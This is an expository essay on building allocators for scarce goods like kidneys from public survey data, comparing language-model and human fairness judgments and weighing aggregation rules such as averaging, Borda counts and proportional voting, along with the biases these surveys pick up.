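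The researchers call the preference for a lottery a stable commitment to fair procedure. In a separate run, a model rated the patient as highly responsible but still chose randomly in 279 answers. In 97 percent of these, the written reasoning acknowledged the responsibility and then gave fairness as the reason to set it aside. But written reasoning may not reveal what produced an answer. The share of random choices also fell from 83 to 64 percent when the researchers asked each question in a fresh conversation. A lottery was still the most common choice, but "stable" overstates how consistent the preference was when the chat history changed.

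Averages also hide large differences between models. GPT-5.5 chose the lottery every time in the run that recorded reasoning, while Llama 4 Scout almost always gave the kidney to the patient without the habit. Without either hospital adopting a policy on smoking, a former smoker would have an even chance at one that used GPT-5.5 and almost no chance at one that used Llama 4 Scout.

Models' judgments can differ from the public's without being wrong. When the patient could not easily have known that the habit was dangerous, the models' average rating of responsibility for the kidney failure fell from 5.07 to 2.08 out of 7. People's average ratings varied by only 0.41 across the same conditions. The models' answers look easier to defend on this point, because anyone who thinks people should bear the consequences of their choices has reason to ask whether the patient knew what the choice involved.

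### Is my own share fair?

People can also judge what they receive, which is a different task from deciding which stranger deserves help. In *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division*, Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues (2025) asked participants to imagine being one of four pirates dividing a treasure. Some said whether their own share was acceptable, and others said whether they would swap it for another pirate's.

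Han, Hosseini and colleagues (2026), in *Fair Like Us?*, gave models the same questions in the same order as 150 of these participants, with ten divisions of ten items each. Seven models gave the same answer as the corresponding participant 55 to 67 percent of the time. Phi-4, a fairly small model, matched most often. GPT-5.6-Terra, the newest model in any of these studies, matched 61 percent of answers, so newer models were not reliably closer to people.

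The models mostly required a larger share than people did before judging a division fair. Your *maximin share* is the value of the worst pile when you divide the ten items into four piles as evenly as you can by your own valuation. When a participant's bundle met this standard but was worth less than a quarter of the whole treasure to them, people judged it fair 46 percent of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra less than 1 percent of the time. When nobody else's bundle was worth more to the recipient than their own, people judged the division fair 81 percent of the time and GPT-5.6-Terra always did.

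People's answers depended heavily on which question they were asked. When asked whether the share was acceptable, they accepted it in 73 percent of answers, but when they could swap it for another, they kept it in only 31 percent. Phi-4 showed a similar drop, from 63 to 26 percent. GPT-5.6-Terra barely changed, from 30 to 26 percent, and DeepSeek-R1 rose from 25 to 46 percent. A share can be acceptable even though another would be better, so this is not strictly a framing effect.

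These results don't show which patient a model would give a kidney to, because none of the pirates is sick, poor or to blame for anything, and the one judging has something to gain. The results are more relevant to a model that negotiates for someone, since it might reject a deal that the person would have accepted.

The fine-tuning result is more relevant to allocators. Han and colleagues trained Phi-4 on 1,190 of the human answers. Its accuracy rose on two versions of the "acceptable" question, but only because it answered yes every time. If 73 percent of people answer yes, a model that always outputs yes is right 73 percent of the time without distinguishing a good share from a terrible one. The same training reduced Gemma 3's accuracy on the swap questions by more than 40 percent. Han and colleagues think the dataset was too small and don't conclude that fine-tuning can never work.

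### Should an allocator copy the spread of answers?

Copying the most common answer is clearly a failure in a model meant to simulate how people respond, though not necessarily in one meant to allocate. A simulation should reproduce people's disagreement, and Han and colleagues sensibly recommend testing it separately on cases where people agree and cases where they don't.

Suppose 70 percent of people would give a kidney to patient A and 30 percent to patient B. An allocator that copied this split would choose A in 70 percent of such cases. Its decision would match that of a randomly chosen member of the public 58 percent of the time (0.7 × 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.3), compared with 70 percent if it always chose A. Copying the split sometimes gives the kidney to the minority's preferred patient, but it satisfies fewer people on average, and perhaps nobody in the survey wanted a lottery with odds of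 70 to 30.

An allocator also should not copy all of the variation in people's answers, because some of it comes from mistakes and some from prejudice. If a fifth of respondents decided by nationality, an allocator that reproduced the full range of answers in proportion would decide a fifth of its cases by nationality.

A model that always follows the majority avoids the randomness but treats a 53 to 47 split the same as a 99 to 1 split. Patients in a group that narrowly loses would lose every time. If many hospitals used the same model, these patients would have nowhere else to go, a danger that Han and colleagues also raise.

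An allocator should therefore copy neither. Its designers can best use the spread of answers to identify which cases people need to decide. Near-unanimous answers may support a fixed rule if the reason behind them is acceptable. If answers stay split, public debate or an equal lottery may be needed. In Penn State's account, Dickerson similarly says that people recognise there may be no single right answer, argue about it openly and write the outcome into their rules.

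After people agree on a rule, designers still have to get a language model to follow it. *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models* found that capable models consistently responded to priorities stated in ordinary language, but not always precisely. For a choice between two patients with a few recorded traits, an explicit formula is safer because designers can check exactly how it treats every patient.

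## Whose answers should count, and how should they be combined?

Designers who build a rule from people's answers have to decide whom to ask and how to combine answers that conflict. The usual method, averaging, can favour a view that most respondents reject.

### Who has a claim to be asked?

Several groups have some claim to help decide who gets a scarce good, and each claim has a weakness.

| Group | Reason to ask them | Main difficulty |
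|---|---|---|
| General public | The rule applies to everyone, and few people know in advance whether they will need the good | Most know little about it |
| Taxpayers | They pay for it | Those who need it most often pay the least tax |
| Professionals | They know what each choice is likely to lead to | Knowing about kidneys is not the same as knowing what is fair |
| Potential recipients | They have the most at stake | Each has a reason to favour people like themselves |
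| People the rule would turn away | They bear the loss, so it matters whether they could accept the rule | They may reject any rule under which they lose |

The usual argument for asking professionals is that they are competent, but being able to estimate survival doesn't settle how much survival should count. Designers can use professionals' survival estimates without giving their views on that question extra weight.

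Freedman objects to professional control for a different reason, which has more to do with consent. A committee sets the priorities in the US national kidney exchange, which leaves out most of the people who will take part in it. The committee also has to guess at the values of a whole society. But patients can ask its members to explain themselves, which they can't do with an anonymous online sample.

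People with more at stake tend to be less impartial. A 70-year-old on dialysis has far more to lose than a healthy 40-year-old and knows more about what waiting for a kidney is like, but she also knows which answer about age would help her. The public isn't fully impartial either. In the survey by Hannan and colleagues, Democrats and Republicans both gave more to members of their own party.

Taxpayers have a strong claim to a say in how much the government spends on housing or tuition aid. That doesn't mean they should decide which applicants get it, let alone that people who pay more tax should get more votes. Potential kidney donors may have a better claim to a say in who receives kidneys, because a rule they find unfair could make them less willing to donate.

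A representative sample of the public may include very few of the people a rule would turn away, such as heavy drinkers with kidney failure, so their answers would barely change an average. They may be more useful for critiquing the survey than for answering it. A former drinker, for example, might object that the survey left out the cause of each patient's kidney failure, an omission that extra responses would not correct.

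### How far do groups disagree?

The choice of respondents matters most where groups disagree. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments with a total of 1,193 people in the United States. The algorithm recommended job applicants for interviews in one experiment and defendants for release on bail in the other.

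Each participant read one of four descriptions of an algorithm. A "fair" algorithm treated similar people equally, whatever their demographic group. An "affirmative" algorithm favoured groups that had historically faced discrimination, and a "discriminatory" one favoured historically privileged groups. The fourth description didn't mention groups. Participants then rated how fair and objective the algorithm was, and how much they trusted and supported it.

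People of all political views and races rated the fair algorithm well and the discriminatory one badly, but they split over the affirmative one. In the hiring experiment, liberals rated the affirmative algorithm about as highly as the fair one, while conservatives rated it about as low as the discriminatory one. In the bail experiment, participants who were not White considered the affirmative algorithm fairer, trusted it more and supported it more than White participants did.

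These political and racial differences were much smaller than the agreement across groups. The type of algorithm accounted for 14 to 24 percent of the variation in ratings that other factors left unexplained, while its interaction with politics or race accounted for only 2 to 3 percent. The results also do not yet show that politics matters for jobs and race for bail, because Lima and colleagues analysed the experiments separately, and liberals in the bail experiment seemed to lean the same way as those in the hiring experiment, though not significantly.

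Part of the disagreement was about who the algorithm would help. The descriptions didn't name any groups, so participants had to supply their own. When asked which groups were historically marginalised, 82 percent mentioned racial minorities, 23 percent mentioned women or men, and 16 percent mentioned people with low incomes. Liberals were generally more likely to name each of the commonly mentioned groups. Two people who gave opposite ratings may have had different beneficiaries in mind, much as Danes and Americans imagined different men on welfare.

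Two sentences about the man removed that national difference. Here, some participants read two paragraphs about past and continuing discrimination, which did not significantly change their ratings. So giving people the same background doesn't always lead them to agree, at least when it is this general.

This kind of disagreement can make the result depend on who takes the survey. Suppose 70 percent of liberals and 30 percent of conservatives want an allocator to give priority to a marginalised group. A sample that is 60 percent liberal would show 54 percent support, and one that is 40 percent liberal would show 46 percent. Researchers can reweight the answers to match a population, but designers still have to choose that population, which could be the country, the city that pays for the housing, or the people who apply for it.

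### When the average sides with the minority

Even after everyone agrees on whom to ask, the method of combining the answers can decide which group wins. In an invented kidney survey, patients differ only in age (younger or older) and drinking (light or heavy). Sixty percent of respondents choose the lighter drinker or, if both patients drink the same amount, the younger one. The other 40 percent choose the older patient or, if both are the same age, the lighter drinker.

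The last column of the table shows each patient's average score across all respondents. A patient scores one point for each of the other three patients that a respondent ranks lower.

| Patient | Rank for the 60% | Rank for the 40% | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Younger, light drinker | 1 | 3 | 2.2 |
| Older, light drinker | 2 | 1 | 2.4 |
| Younger, heavy drinker | 3 | 4 | 0.6 |
| Older, heavy drinker | 4 | 2 | 0.8 |

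The survey draws both patients in each pair at random, and respondents pick either one if the two are identical. In the larger group, younger patients win 62.5 percent of their comparisons and older patients win 37.5 percent, so the AMCE of youth (the average change in the chance of being chosen) is +0.25. In the smaller group, younger patients win 25 percent and older patients 75 percent, which makes it −0.50. For everyone together, it is:

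0.6 × 0.25 + 0.4 × (−0.50) = −0.05

Being younger lowers a patient's chance of being chosen by five percentage points on average, even though 60 percent of respondents would choose the younger of two patients who drank the same amount. This happens because the other 40 percent always choose the older patient, while the 60 percent decide by age in only half of the comparisons between a younger and an older patient.

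Ranking patients by their average points would put the older light drinker first. If respondents voted on each pair instead, the younger light drinker would come first, and the whole order would match that of the larger group, the 60 percent. The two groups disagree about three of the six possible pairs, and the ranking by average points matches the 40 percent's order on two of them. Designers who use the average are therefore taking a side on age, perhaps without noticing.

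The sign of the AMCE also depends on which patients the survey shows. If 90 percent of them were light drinkers, the larger group would decide more comparisons by age, and the AMCE would be about +0.05.

### The dispute over the AMCE

Abramson, Kocak and Magazinnik (2022), in *What Do We Learn about Voter Preferences from Conjoint Experiments?*, criticise the AMCE because a positive AMCE doesn't mean that most people prefer the trait. They conclude that it reveals little about the questions political scientists usually ask. They also show that, when all traits are equally common and independent, the AMCE is a version of the Borda count, the voting rule used in the last column of the table. In that column, younger patients average 1.4 points and older patients 1.6. Dividing the difference of −0.2 by the number of kinds of patient, four, gives −0.05 again.

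Supporters of the AMCE, including the three political scientists who introduced it, accept the result but not the conclusion. They reply that the AMCE correctly measures a trait's average effect on a candidate's vote share, whatever voters' preferences look like, provided the survey's respondents and profiles resemble the voters and candidates in the election. Most election researchers want to know about vote share. In a review of 82 articles, 87 percent studied it or its equivalent for individual voters.

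They add that a majority preference can be trivial. Most voters are right-handed and might prefer a right-handed candidate if all else were equal, but real candidates always differ in ways that matter more, so handedness would hardly change anyone's vote. The AMCE for handedness would be close to zero, making it a better guide to the election than the size of the majority.

The two sides mostly agree on the mathematics but disagree about which question matters. *Identification of Preferences in Forced-Choice Conjoint Experiments* (2021) similarly distinguishes finding out what people prefer from estimating what gets a profile chosen. Voting theorists face the same choice. In *Balancing democracy*, Nitzan and Nitzan (2024) judge voting rules by how far they depart from the principles of respect for the majority and for the intensity of preferences. Maskin (2022) defends the Borda count partly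 because it responds to intensity.

"Intensity" here, however, means only how much importance people give one feature relative to another. The smaller group has more influence over age, and correspondingly less over drinking, because its members put age ahead of drinking. This doesn't mean they care more about kidney allocation than anyone else. A person who cares deeply about the decision and a person who barely cares have the same influence if they rank the patients in the same order.

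### Which quantity does an allocator need?

A candidate wants to know what will win votes across a whole electorate, but an allocator with one kidney needs to know what share of people would choose each particular patient over the others, and whether some groups see the choice differently. In the invented survey, 60 percent would choose a younger light drinker over an older light drinker, and nobody would choose a younger heavy drinker over an older light drinker. An AMCE of −0.05 would be a poor guide to either decision.

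If the allocator only breaks ties between patients who are alike except in age, designers need the share of respondents who prefer the younger patient in such pairs. Abramson and colleagues' criticism is about that share and seems decisive for this use. If patients differ in several ways, designers need the share for each combination of traits.

Ordinary conjoint surveys rarely collect enough answers to measure preferences for each possible pair of patients directly. With eight yes-or-no attributes, there are more than 16,000 ways to pair a younger patient with an older one. If a thousand respondents judged 20 pairs each, and every pair compared a younger and an older patient, there would be barely more than one answer per possible pair. Researchers can fit a model to fill the gaps, but estimating how many individuals prefer a trait is much harder because each person answers so few questions.

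A survey for an allocator should therefore use few attributes or ask each person many questions. The kidney survey by Freedman and colleagues did both, so the researchers could simply count the answers to find which patient profile the majority chose in each pair, without a statistical model.

### Letting models of people vote

Designers can fit a model to each person's answers and combine the models' predicted choices by voting, rather than reduce everyone's answers to one set of weights from the start. Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017) built such a system in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, using data from the Moral Machine website. They fitted separate weights for 1.3 million visitors from over 18 million comparisons between accidents described by 23 features. The system was meant for dilemmas that neither technical solutions nor the law could resolve.

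Noothigattu and colleagues averaged the weights of 1.3 million models into a single summary model in advance, because a car about to crash can't run them all. The car would then choose the option with the highest average score. They proved that, with a single summary model, this option would be a winner under the Borda count and most other familiar voting rules, so designers don't seem to need to choose a voting rule.

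But averaging the weights already determines part of that choice. In the invented survey, suppose the larger group gives youth a weight of 1 and light drinking a weight of 2, and the smaller group gives them −2 and 1. The average weight on youth is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × (−2) = −0.2. The younger light drinker therefore ranks below the older one, although the younger one would get 60 percent of the votes from the individual models.

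Noothigattu and colleagues tested how much this matters by comparing the average model with a Borda count over the individual models. The two methods picked the same winner 98.2 percent of the time with two options and 95.1 percent of the time with ten, so averaging lost little accuracy with these visitors and these accidents. This doesn't show that the system treats dissenters well, because with two options the Borda count follows the majority, and a system that ignored every minority would have scored 100 percent.

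Averaging also gives more influence to people who answer consistently, because their weights are larger overall. Suppose two respondents each have weights of 0.10 per life-year and −0.10 per daily drink, so one life-year offsets one daily drink. A third answers very consistently and has weights of 0.40 and −2.00, so it takes five life-years to offset one drink. The average weights are 0.20 and −0.73, or about 3.7 life-years per drink. Scaling each person's weights to the same overall size before averaging would reduce this to about 1.5.

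The individual models were also rough. Visitors gave an average of about 14 answers each. In a simulation with only ten features, models based on 30 answers per person picked the right winner 84 percent of the time, rising to 92 percent with 100 answers. Noothigattu and colleagues accept that some visitors were poorly informed or hasty, but expect much of the noise to cancel out in the average. That may well be true of random mistakes, but averaging would not remove a misunderstanding that many visitors share.

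### Stakeholders who set their own voting power

WeBuildAI, which Lee and colleagues described in 2019, used a similar method with far fewer voters. It helped 412 Food Rescue, a nonprofit in Pittsburgh, decide which food pantries and other organisations should receive donated food. The voters were a few dozen people directly involved in the donations: the nonprofit's employees, volunteers who delivered the food, and representatives of the organisations that gave or received it.

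According to Noothigattu and colleagues, some of whom worked on the project, these voters were well informed and unusually thoughtful. Many answered up to 100 questions, and the resulting models predicted people's choices with roughly 90 percent accuracy. For each donation, the models ranked the possible recipients, and a Borda count combined the rankings. WeBuildAI thus openly used the Borda count, the rule that an AMCE applies by default.

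Participants also decided how much each group's votes should count. In most surveys, this depends on who happens to take part, as it did with the hospital staff in Larkin's kidney exercise. Letting participants set the weights makes the decision visible but doesn't fully solve the problem, because someone still has to choose which participants set them. If half of them are volunteers, volunteers have half of the say over how much volunteers should count. In this case, the people who ate the food had a voice only through the organisations that served them.

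Another drawback of the Borda count is that a change in the list of recipients can reverse the order of those who remain. Noothigattu and colleagues give an example that works just as well with patients. One voter ranks five patients in the order X, U, V, Y, W, and another ranks them Y, W, X, U, V. With four points for first place and none for last, X wins with 6 points to Y's 5. If U and V leave the waiting list, first place is worth two points, and Y beats X by 3 points to 2, even though neither voter has changed their mind about X or Y.

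Averaged weights avoid this, because each patient's score depends only on that patient's own traits. Maskin argues that requiring other candidates never to affect the result is too strict, because a rule that meets this requirement cannot respond to how strongly people hold their preferences. Letting other candidates affect the result in order to capture that intensity may be reasonable in an election with a fixed list of candidates, but it is harder to defend to patient X, who missed out on a kidney because two lower-ranked patients left the list.

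### What averaging does to a minority

*Moral Machine or Tyranny of the Majority?* (Feffer, Heidari and Lipton, 2023) studies how often a minority gets its way when designers average people's weights. It assumes two groups, each of whose members share the same weights, and scales everyone's weights to the same overall size.

Suppose 70 percent of people care only about life-years gained, and 30 percent care only about time on the waiting list. The averaged rule gives life-years a weight of 0.7 and waiting time a weight of 0.3. When one patient is ahead on life-years and the other on waiting time, the patient the minority favors wins only if the lead in waiting time is more than about 2.3 times (0.7 / 0.3) the lead in life-years. If differences between patients are equally likely in every direction, as Feffer and colleagues assume, the minority wins about 26 percent of these disputes, which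 is less than its 30 percent share of the population.

The shortfall grows as the groups' views move further apart. Feffer and colleagues treat each set of weights as an arrow, and the two arrows in this example are at a right angle. If the angle were 150 degrees, meaning the groups wanted nearly opposite things, the 30 percent minority would win only about 13 percent of disputes.

In the earlier survey with two yes-or-no attributes, averaging helped the minority instead. Many of the disputed pairs differed only in age, the trait the minority cared about most. So averaging can give a minority too little influence or too much, depending on which cases come up. Designers can't assume it produces a fair compromise.

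All of this assumes honest answers. If the majority knew what the minority would say, it could pretend to count a long wait against a patient by reporting weights of 0.90 on life-years and −0.43 on waiting time. The average weight on waiting time would then be 0.7 × (−0.43) + 0.3 × 1, or about zero, and the majority would win every dispute. Feffer and colleagues prove that a majority can always do something like this. Sometimes the two groups never settle on a pair of answers, because one of them can always gain by changing its own, but whenever they do settle, the majority wins every dispute.

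Anonymous survey respondents are unlikely to know enough to try this. The risk is more serious with a small panel whose members know one another's interests and vote repeatedly. *Classes of Aggregation Rules for Ethical Decision Making in Automated Systems* (2022) raises a different problem with open websites, where people may gain influence by voting several times.

### Protecting minorities

Using the median of each weight instead of the average would remove any one person's incentive to lie, but it would be worse for the minority. In the example, the median weight on waiting time is zero, so the majority would win every dispute even if everyone answered honestly.

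A *random dictatorship* applies the preferences of one randomly drawn person. The 30 percent would then win 30 percent of disputes on average, and nobody would gain by lying, since their answers matter only if they are drawn. Freedman's kidney algorithm, which draws new weights for each donor, works in much the same way. Economists have called random dictatorship unattractive because it leaves too much to chance and ignores everyone but the person drawn.

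*Proportional Aggregation of Preferences for Sequential Decision Making* (Chandak, Goel and Peters, 2023) shows how to achieve proportional results without a lottery by tracking who has won earlier decisions. If 40 percent of voters agree with one another every time, they should approve of at least 40 percent of the decisions. If they agree only half the time, a stronger version of this requirement guarantees them 20 percent.

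Sequential Phragmén is one rule for combining answers, and it can be illustrated with a group in which 60 people disagree with the other 40 about every decision. Each decision carries a load of one unit, split equally among the people who approve of it. The rule picks the option whose supporters would end up with the smaller load per person, including their load from earlier decisions.

- First decision: a win would cost the majority 1/60 each and the minority 1/40 each, so the majority wins.
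- Second decision: another win would bring the majority's total to 2/60 each, which is more than 1/40, so the minority wins.
- After five decisions, the majority has won three and the minority two.

Chandak and colleagues tried rules of this kind on the Moral Machine data, with one model for each country. Unless the countries already had very similar preferences, the rules satisfied the countries more equally than a single model trained on everyone's answers. This supports their reply to Feffer and colleagues that models can be combined by voting without the majority always winning. But giving each country one vote is also a choice about whose answers count, since it gives a person in a small country much more influence than a person in a large one.

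Proportional voting gives voters their fair share of decisions over time, but it can be unfair to patients, who may have only one chance at a kidney. If the majority decides who gets Monday's kidney and the minority decides who gets Tuesday's, a younger patient could be chosen on Monday and an identical one could lose to the same kind of rival on Tuesday.

Proportional voting also protects people who hold a minority view, but they may not be the patients who lose the kidney. In the invented survey, the two groups disagree about age, but both choose the lighter drinker when two patients are the same age. The rule would let each group decide a share of the cases where they disagree about age, and a heavy drinker would still lose to a light drinker of the same age every time. Protecting heavy drinkers would require a limit on what the votes can decide, such as a ban on using drinking as a trait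 or a guaranteed share of the kidneys.

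## When does a stated judgment fail to express a considered value?

A stated judgment fails to express a considered value when the person would withdraw it after learning the relevant facts and thinking it over. Slips and answers that depend on wording are often failures of this kind. But a respondent can also think carefully and reach a view that no hospital should act on, which is a different problem. Both problems matter because the case for building an allocator from a survey depends on three claims:

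1. An allocator should follow the public's considered values.
2. People's choices in a survey reveal their considered values.
3. A model fitted to those choices preserves the values.

If all three are true, the allocator should follow the model. If they are only mostly true, the errors add up. Suppose nine in ten survey choices match what respondents would decide on reflection, and the model reproduces nine in ten of all the survey choices. If the two kinds of error are unrelated, the model's choice will conflict with people's considered values in 18 percent of cases.

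### Why follow the public at all?

Survival statistics can't establish what an allocator should prioritize. As Knight argues in *The Method of Reflective Equilibrium*, nobody can derive moral principles from morally neutral facts, so we have little choice but to appeal to some kind of human judgment.

One reason to use the public's judgment is that people pay for public health care through compulsory taxes or insurance contributions. Another is that ordinary people have fewer theories to defend. *Reflective Equilibrium: Individual or Public?* argues that public opinion is a better source of judgments about particular cases than philosophers' opinions, because commitments to principles have not biased it. For example, a philosopher who has defended luck egalitarianism for 20 years may interpret every case involving a heavy drinker as further support for the theory.

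Neither argument shows that the majority is right. Rogowski and John (2024), in *Preferences as fairness judgments*, review how health economists use preference surveys to decide which treatments public insurers should cover. They point out that a popular judgment can still be unjustified, for example if it discriminates unfairly against disabled people. Survey results are facts about what people chose, so designers need a further moral premise to conclude what an allocator should do.

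One candidate principle, that society should satisfy people's preferences as far as possible and give stronger ones more weight, would also count hostile preferences. If many people strongly want former prisoners to be denied kidney transplants, their wish is weighed against those former prisoners' wish to live. Rogowski and John quote the philosopher John Rawls, who held that the strength of a desire is no argument for satisfying it, just as the strength of a conviction is no argument for its truth.

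Rogowski and John prefer a premise based on agreement. They hold that a survey answer can be a judgment about what is fair, even when it goes against the respondent's own interests. An adult without children may want an insurer to pay for treating children with severe hereditary diseases, although she would get more out of a free yoga course. Rogowski and John propose that patients, doctors, elected politicians and experts first argue about the criteria and their weights. A population survey would then test whether the public could accept the result, for instance by checking whether two-thirds of people hold weights close to the group's. If they don't, the group would have to justify the difference.

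This limits surveys to checking a decision rather than determining it. It also avoids relying on an average that may match nobody's view. But as Rogowski and John acknowledge, people in a weak position may agree to bad terms because refusing would leave them even worse off. Heavy drinkers with kidney failure might agree to a rule that gives them very few kidneys if the alternative were none.

The view that an allocator should follow the public's considered values is most plausible when the choice is between morally acceptable rules. Reasonable people can put waiting time ahead of years of life gained, or the reverse. Someone has to choose, and the public has a better claim to do so than a software team. Majority support is a much weaker argument for a rule that treats some patients' lives as worth less.

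### What makes a judgment considered?

The idea of a considered judgment comes from Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* (1971). His method starts with a person's moral reactions and removes the ones that are probably unreliable. According to Encyclopedia.com's *Reflective Equilibrium*, the person drops judgments that change over time, that she has little confidence in, or that she made while distraught. More generally, she drops any she formed when there was an obvious reason to suspect error. The rest are her considered judgments.

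She then looks for principles that would explain them. Some principles will conflict with her judgments, and she revises one or the other until they agree. Rawls called this state of agreement *reflective equilibrium*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes the method as "the mutual adjustment of principles and judgments" in light of relevant arguments and theories.

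Suppose a respondent thinks a 30-year-old should get a kidney before a 70-year-old, and justifies this with the principle that kidneys should go to whoever would gain the most years of life. The principle also implies that a patient whose disability shortens her life should have lower priority than a patient of the same age without a disability. She finds this unacceptable, so she limits the principle and gives equal priority to everyone who would gain at least ten years. But if the 70-year-old would gain 12 years, the new principle no longer favours the 30-year-old. She must then revise the principle again or give up her original judgment.

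Any judgment can be revised in this process, however firmly the person holds it. Rawls also did not assume that anyone would ever complete it, or that everyone who did would reach the same conclusions.

A survey respondent meets some of Rawls's conditions for a considered judgment quite well. Unlike a patient's brother, she is usually calm, has nothing to gain and judges a specific case, which many people find easier than stating a principle. This is the best reason to think that survey choices reveal considered values, and it is strongest for easy pairs, where nearly everyone gives the same answer every time.

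Most respondents never check their answers against a principle or hear an argument against them. Rogowski and John add that ranking complicated options is mentally demanding, and that people facing a real decision, such as elective surgery, usually ask for advice and change their minds in response. A survey therefore collects the judgments people start with, before they reflect on them.

Philosophers disagree about whether the initial filter is necessary. *Reflective equilibrium is enough* argues against selecting considered judgments in advance. Even if that is right for a person who keeps reflecting, it doesn't help the designers of an allocator. Fitting a model includes no step for reconsidering the survey answers, so any bad judgment in the data stays there.

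### Which failures discredit a judgment?

Survey answers can go wrong in several ways, and they don't all count against the respondent's judgment to the same extent.

| Problem | Example | What it discredits |
|---|---|---|
| Random error | She means to choose patient A but clicks on B | That answer, but not her view |
| Dependence on framing | She penalises drinking when asked who should get the kidney, but not when asked who should be refused | The assumption that either answer alone shows her view |
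| Missing facts | She thinks drinking destroyed the patient's kidneys, but it didn't | The judgment, if the truth would change it |
| Change of mind | She stops counting work hours after thinking about why they would matter | The earlier judgment |
| Excluded reason | She ranks a patient last because he is disabled | Possibly nothing about whether this is her view, but it is wrong to act on it |

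A random error is the least troubling kind of failure, because the respondent would correct it as soon as she noticed it. Framing effects are worse because, if she gives opposite answers to two descriptions of the same choice, at least one answer misrepresents her view, but we can't tell which from the answers alone. She might resolve the conflict if she saw both descriptions together.

A respondent may lack facts about the patient or about what the patient's life is like. Rogowski and John note that people judging how bad it is to be paraplegic or deaf may not realise how well they would adapt. A respondent who underestimates this adaptation may give a disabled patient lower priority because she thinks the kidney would do him less good. As with the respondent who wrongly blames a patient's drinking for his kidney failure, the test is whether she would change her answer on learning the truth.

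Some distorted judgments would pass every one of these tests. Rogowski and John describe poor people who have lived with untreated pain for so long that they no longer expect the care that richer people get. A dialysis patient in that position might say, calmly and consistently, that others should go first. Her answer is weak evidence of what she is owed, even though she may know all the medical facts.

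A respondent who changes her answer may still be expressing a considered value. In their study of repeated kidney choices, Keswani and colleagues distinguish legitimate changes, which come from reflection or new values, from arbitrary ones caused by things like tiredness. An allocator should follow only the legitimate changes, but the choices alone don't show which those are. A later answer should count for more than an earlier one if the respondent can explain what changed her mind.

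### Reasons an allocator should not act on

A survey may accurately record a judgment that is based on an excluded reason. If a respondent thinks disabled people's lives are worth less, and still thinks so after reflection, her answer expresses her considered value. Her answer is consistent with the claim that surveys reveal values, but it is an objection to the claim that an allocator should follow those values.

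*Identifying And Exploring Bias In Public Opinion On Scarce Resource Allocation* (2022) reports a conjoint experiment in which a nationally representative sample of American adults allocated a ventilator to one of two COVID-19 patients who were equally likely to survive in the short term. Respondents were 5.5 percentage points less likely to choose a patient with a disability than one without. This bias was associated with being older and having more education. Conservatives were much less likely to choose transgender patients than other patients, while liberals and moderates favoured Black and Asian patients over white ones.

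The disability result may have other explanations, even though the patients had equal short-term survival. Some respondents may have assumed that the disabled patient would die sooner in the long term or have a worse life. Each respondent also judges only a few pairs, so they may never notice the pattern. Some might be appalled to learn of it, in which case it doesn't reflect their considered values.

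If designers build this bias into the score as even a slight penalty, an allocator that always picks the higher score will choose a non-disabled patient over an otherwise identical disabled one every time.

In a different experiment, reported in *Biases in COVID-19 Medical Resource Dilemmas*, Michailidou (2021) found that participants departed from the medically best allocation more often to help women than to help men. She found no effect of the patient's race. Evidently, the biases that appear depend on the sample and the task, so designers can't assume that a trait is harmless because one survey showed no effect.

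Giving the decision to doctors would not remove the problem. In *Disability Bias in Patient Prioritization*, Mor, Peled-Raz and colleagues (2026) asked 125 Israeli physicians and medical students to rank eight invented patients for ventilators. All eight were 50-year-old men with pneumonia and respiratory failure who differed only in whether they were paralysed from the waist down, had children and had a job. Although participants could rank patients equally, 61.6 percent ranked a paralysed man below an otherwise identical man at least once, and 38.4 percent did so in all four possible comparisons.

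Participants with more negative attitudes towards disabled people, such as seeing them as a burden on their families, were more likely to do this. Mor and colleagues also found that these participants gave more weight to patients' social and family roles, which was associated with ranking paralysed men lower. This second result is partly circular, because the measure of social and family roles included how much the paralysis itself had influenced the ranking. The rankings are still troubling, although participants were recruited through professional contacts and may not be typical of Israeli doctors.

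The law excludes some of these reasons. Bagenstos (2020), in *Who Gets the Ventilator?*, argues that American triage rules that explicitly gave disabled people lower priority violated three federal laws, including the Americans with Disabilities Act. *Disability Law and the Case for Evidence-Based Triage in a Pandemic* argues that hospitals may still try to save more lives and more years of life if they don't use unfair classifications. The federal civil rights office closed a complaint against Pennsylvania after the state removed references to specific disabilities from its guidelines and added language about individual assessments. The revised guidelines still considered each patient's chance of benefiting.

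On this view, an allocator may count a patient's own prognosis but not the disability itself. A survey that lists only "has a disability" can't separate the two, because some respondents will treat it as information about survival and others as a reason in itself. Deleting the disability weight from the model may not be enough, because a model that also counts the hours a patient could work after the transplant may penalise many of the same people.

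A reason that many people would defend openly, such as criminal record, can have a similar effect. Suppose 10 percent of people in each of two racial groups have committed a violent crime, but the police and courts convict 60 percent of the offenders in one group and 30 percent in the other. Then 6 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second have a record. An allocator that puts people with a record last will put twice as large a share of the first group at the bottom, even though both groups committed violent crime at the same rate and the model never uses race.

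The respondents in this example may sincerely believe that violent people should wait longer, and may not care about race. The allocator still fails to do what they wanted, because a conviction is a biased measure of violence. Medical measures can have the same problem. NYU's *Racial Bias in Ventilator Triage Guidelines* summarises an article by Schmidt, Roberts and Eneanya on an organ-failure score that many states used to ration ventilators. A higher score meant lower priority, and Black patients averaged 9.2 while white patients averaged 7.5.

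A reason can be acceptable even if it conflicts with an official guideline. *Which features of patients are morally relevant in ventilator triage?* reports that 57 percent of participants in a British survey thought having young children or elderly relatives to care for should count in a patient's favour, while 41 percent were neutral. The British Medical Association's guidance gave priority to essential workers but didn't include family carers among them. The public's answer is a reason to reconsider that guidance, because people can defend it by pointing to the relatives who need care, without claiming that other patients' lives are worth less. A designer who excludes a popular reason should be able to explain what is wrong with it.

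### Does the model preserve what people meant?

Even if the choices are sound, a model can misdescribe the thinking behind them. The best evidence of this comes from interviews that Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues conducted with 20 members of the American public for *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?* (2025). They asked each participant to imagine joining a hospital committee as a community member and proposing rules for allocating kidneys. Participants said which features should count, chose between the patients in three pairs, and explained their choices.

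Interview participants who were shown five descriptions of how people decide mostly said that assigning weights to features, or using if-then rules, came closest to what they did. This appears to support the use of weights, but the many participants who said weights fitted best could only say which features mattered more, not by how much.

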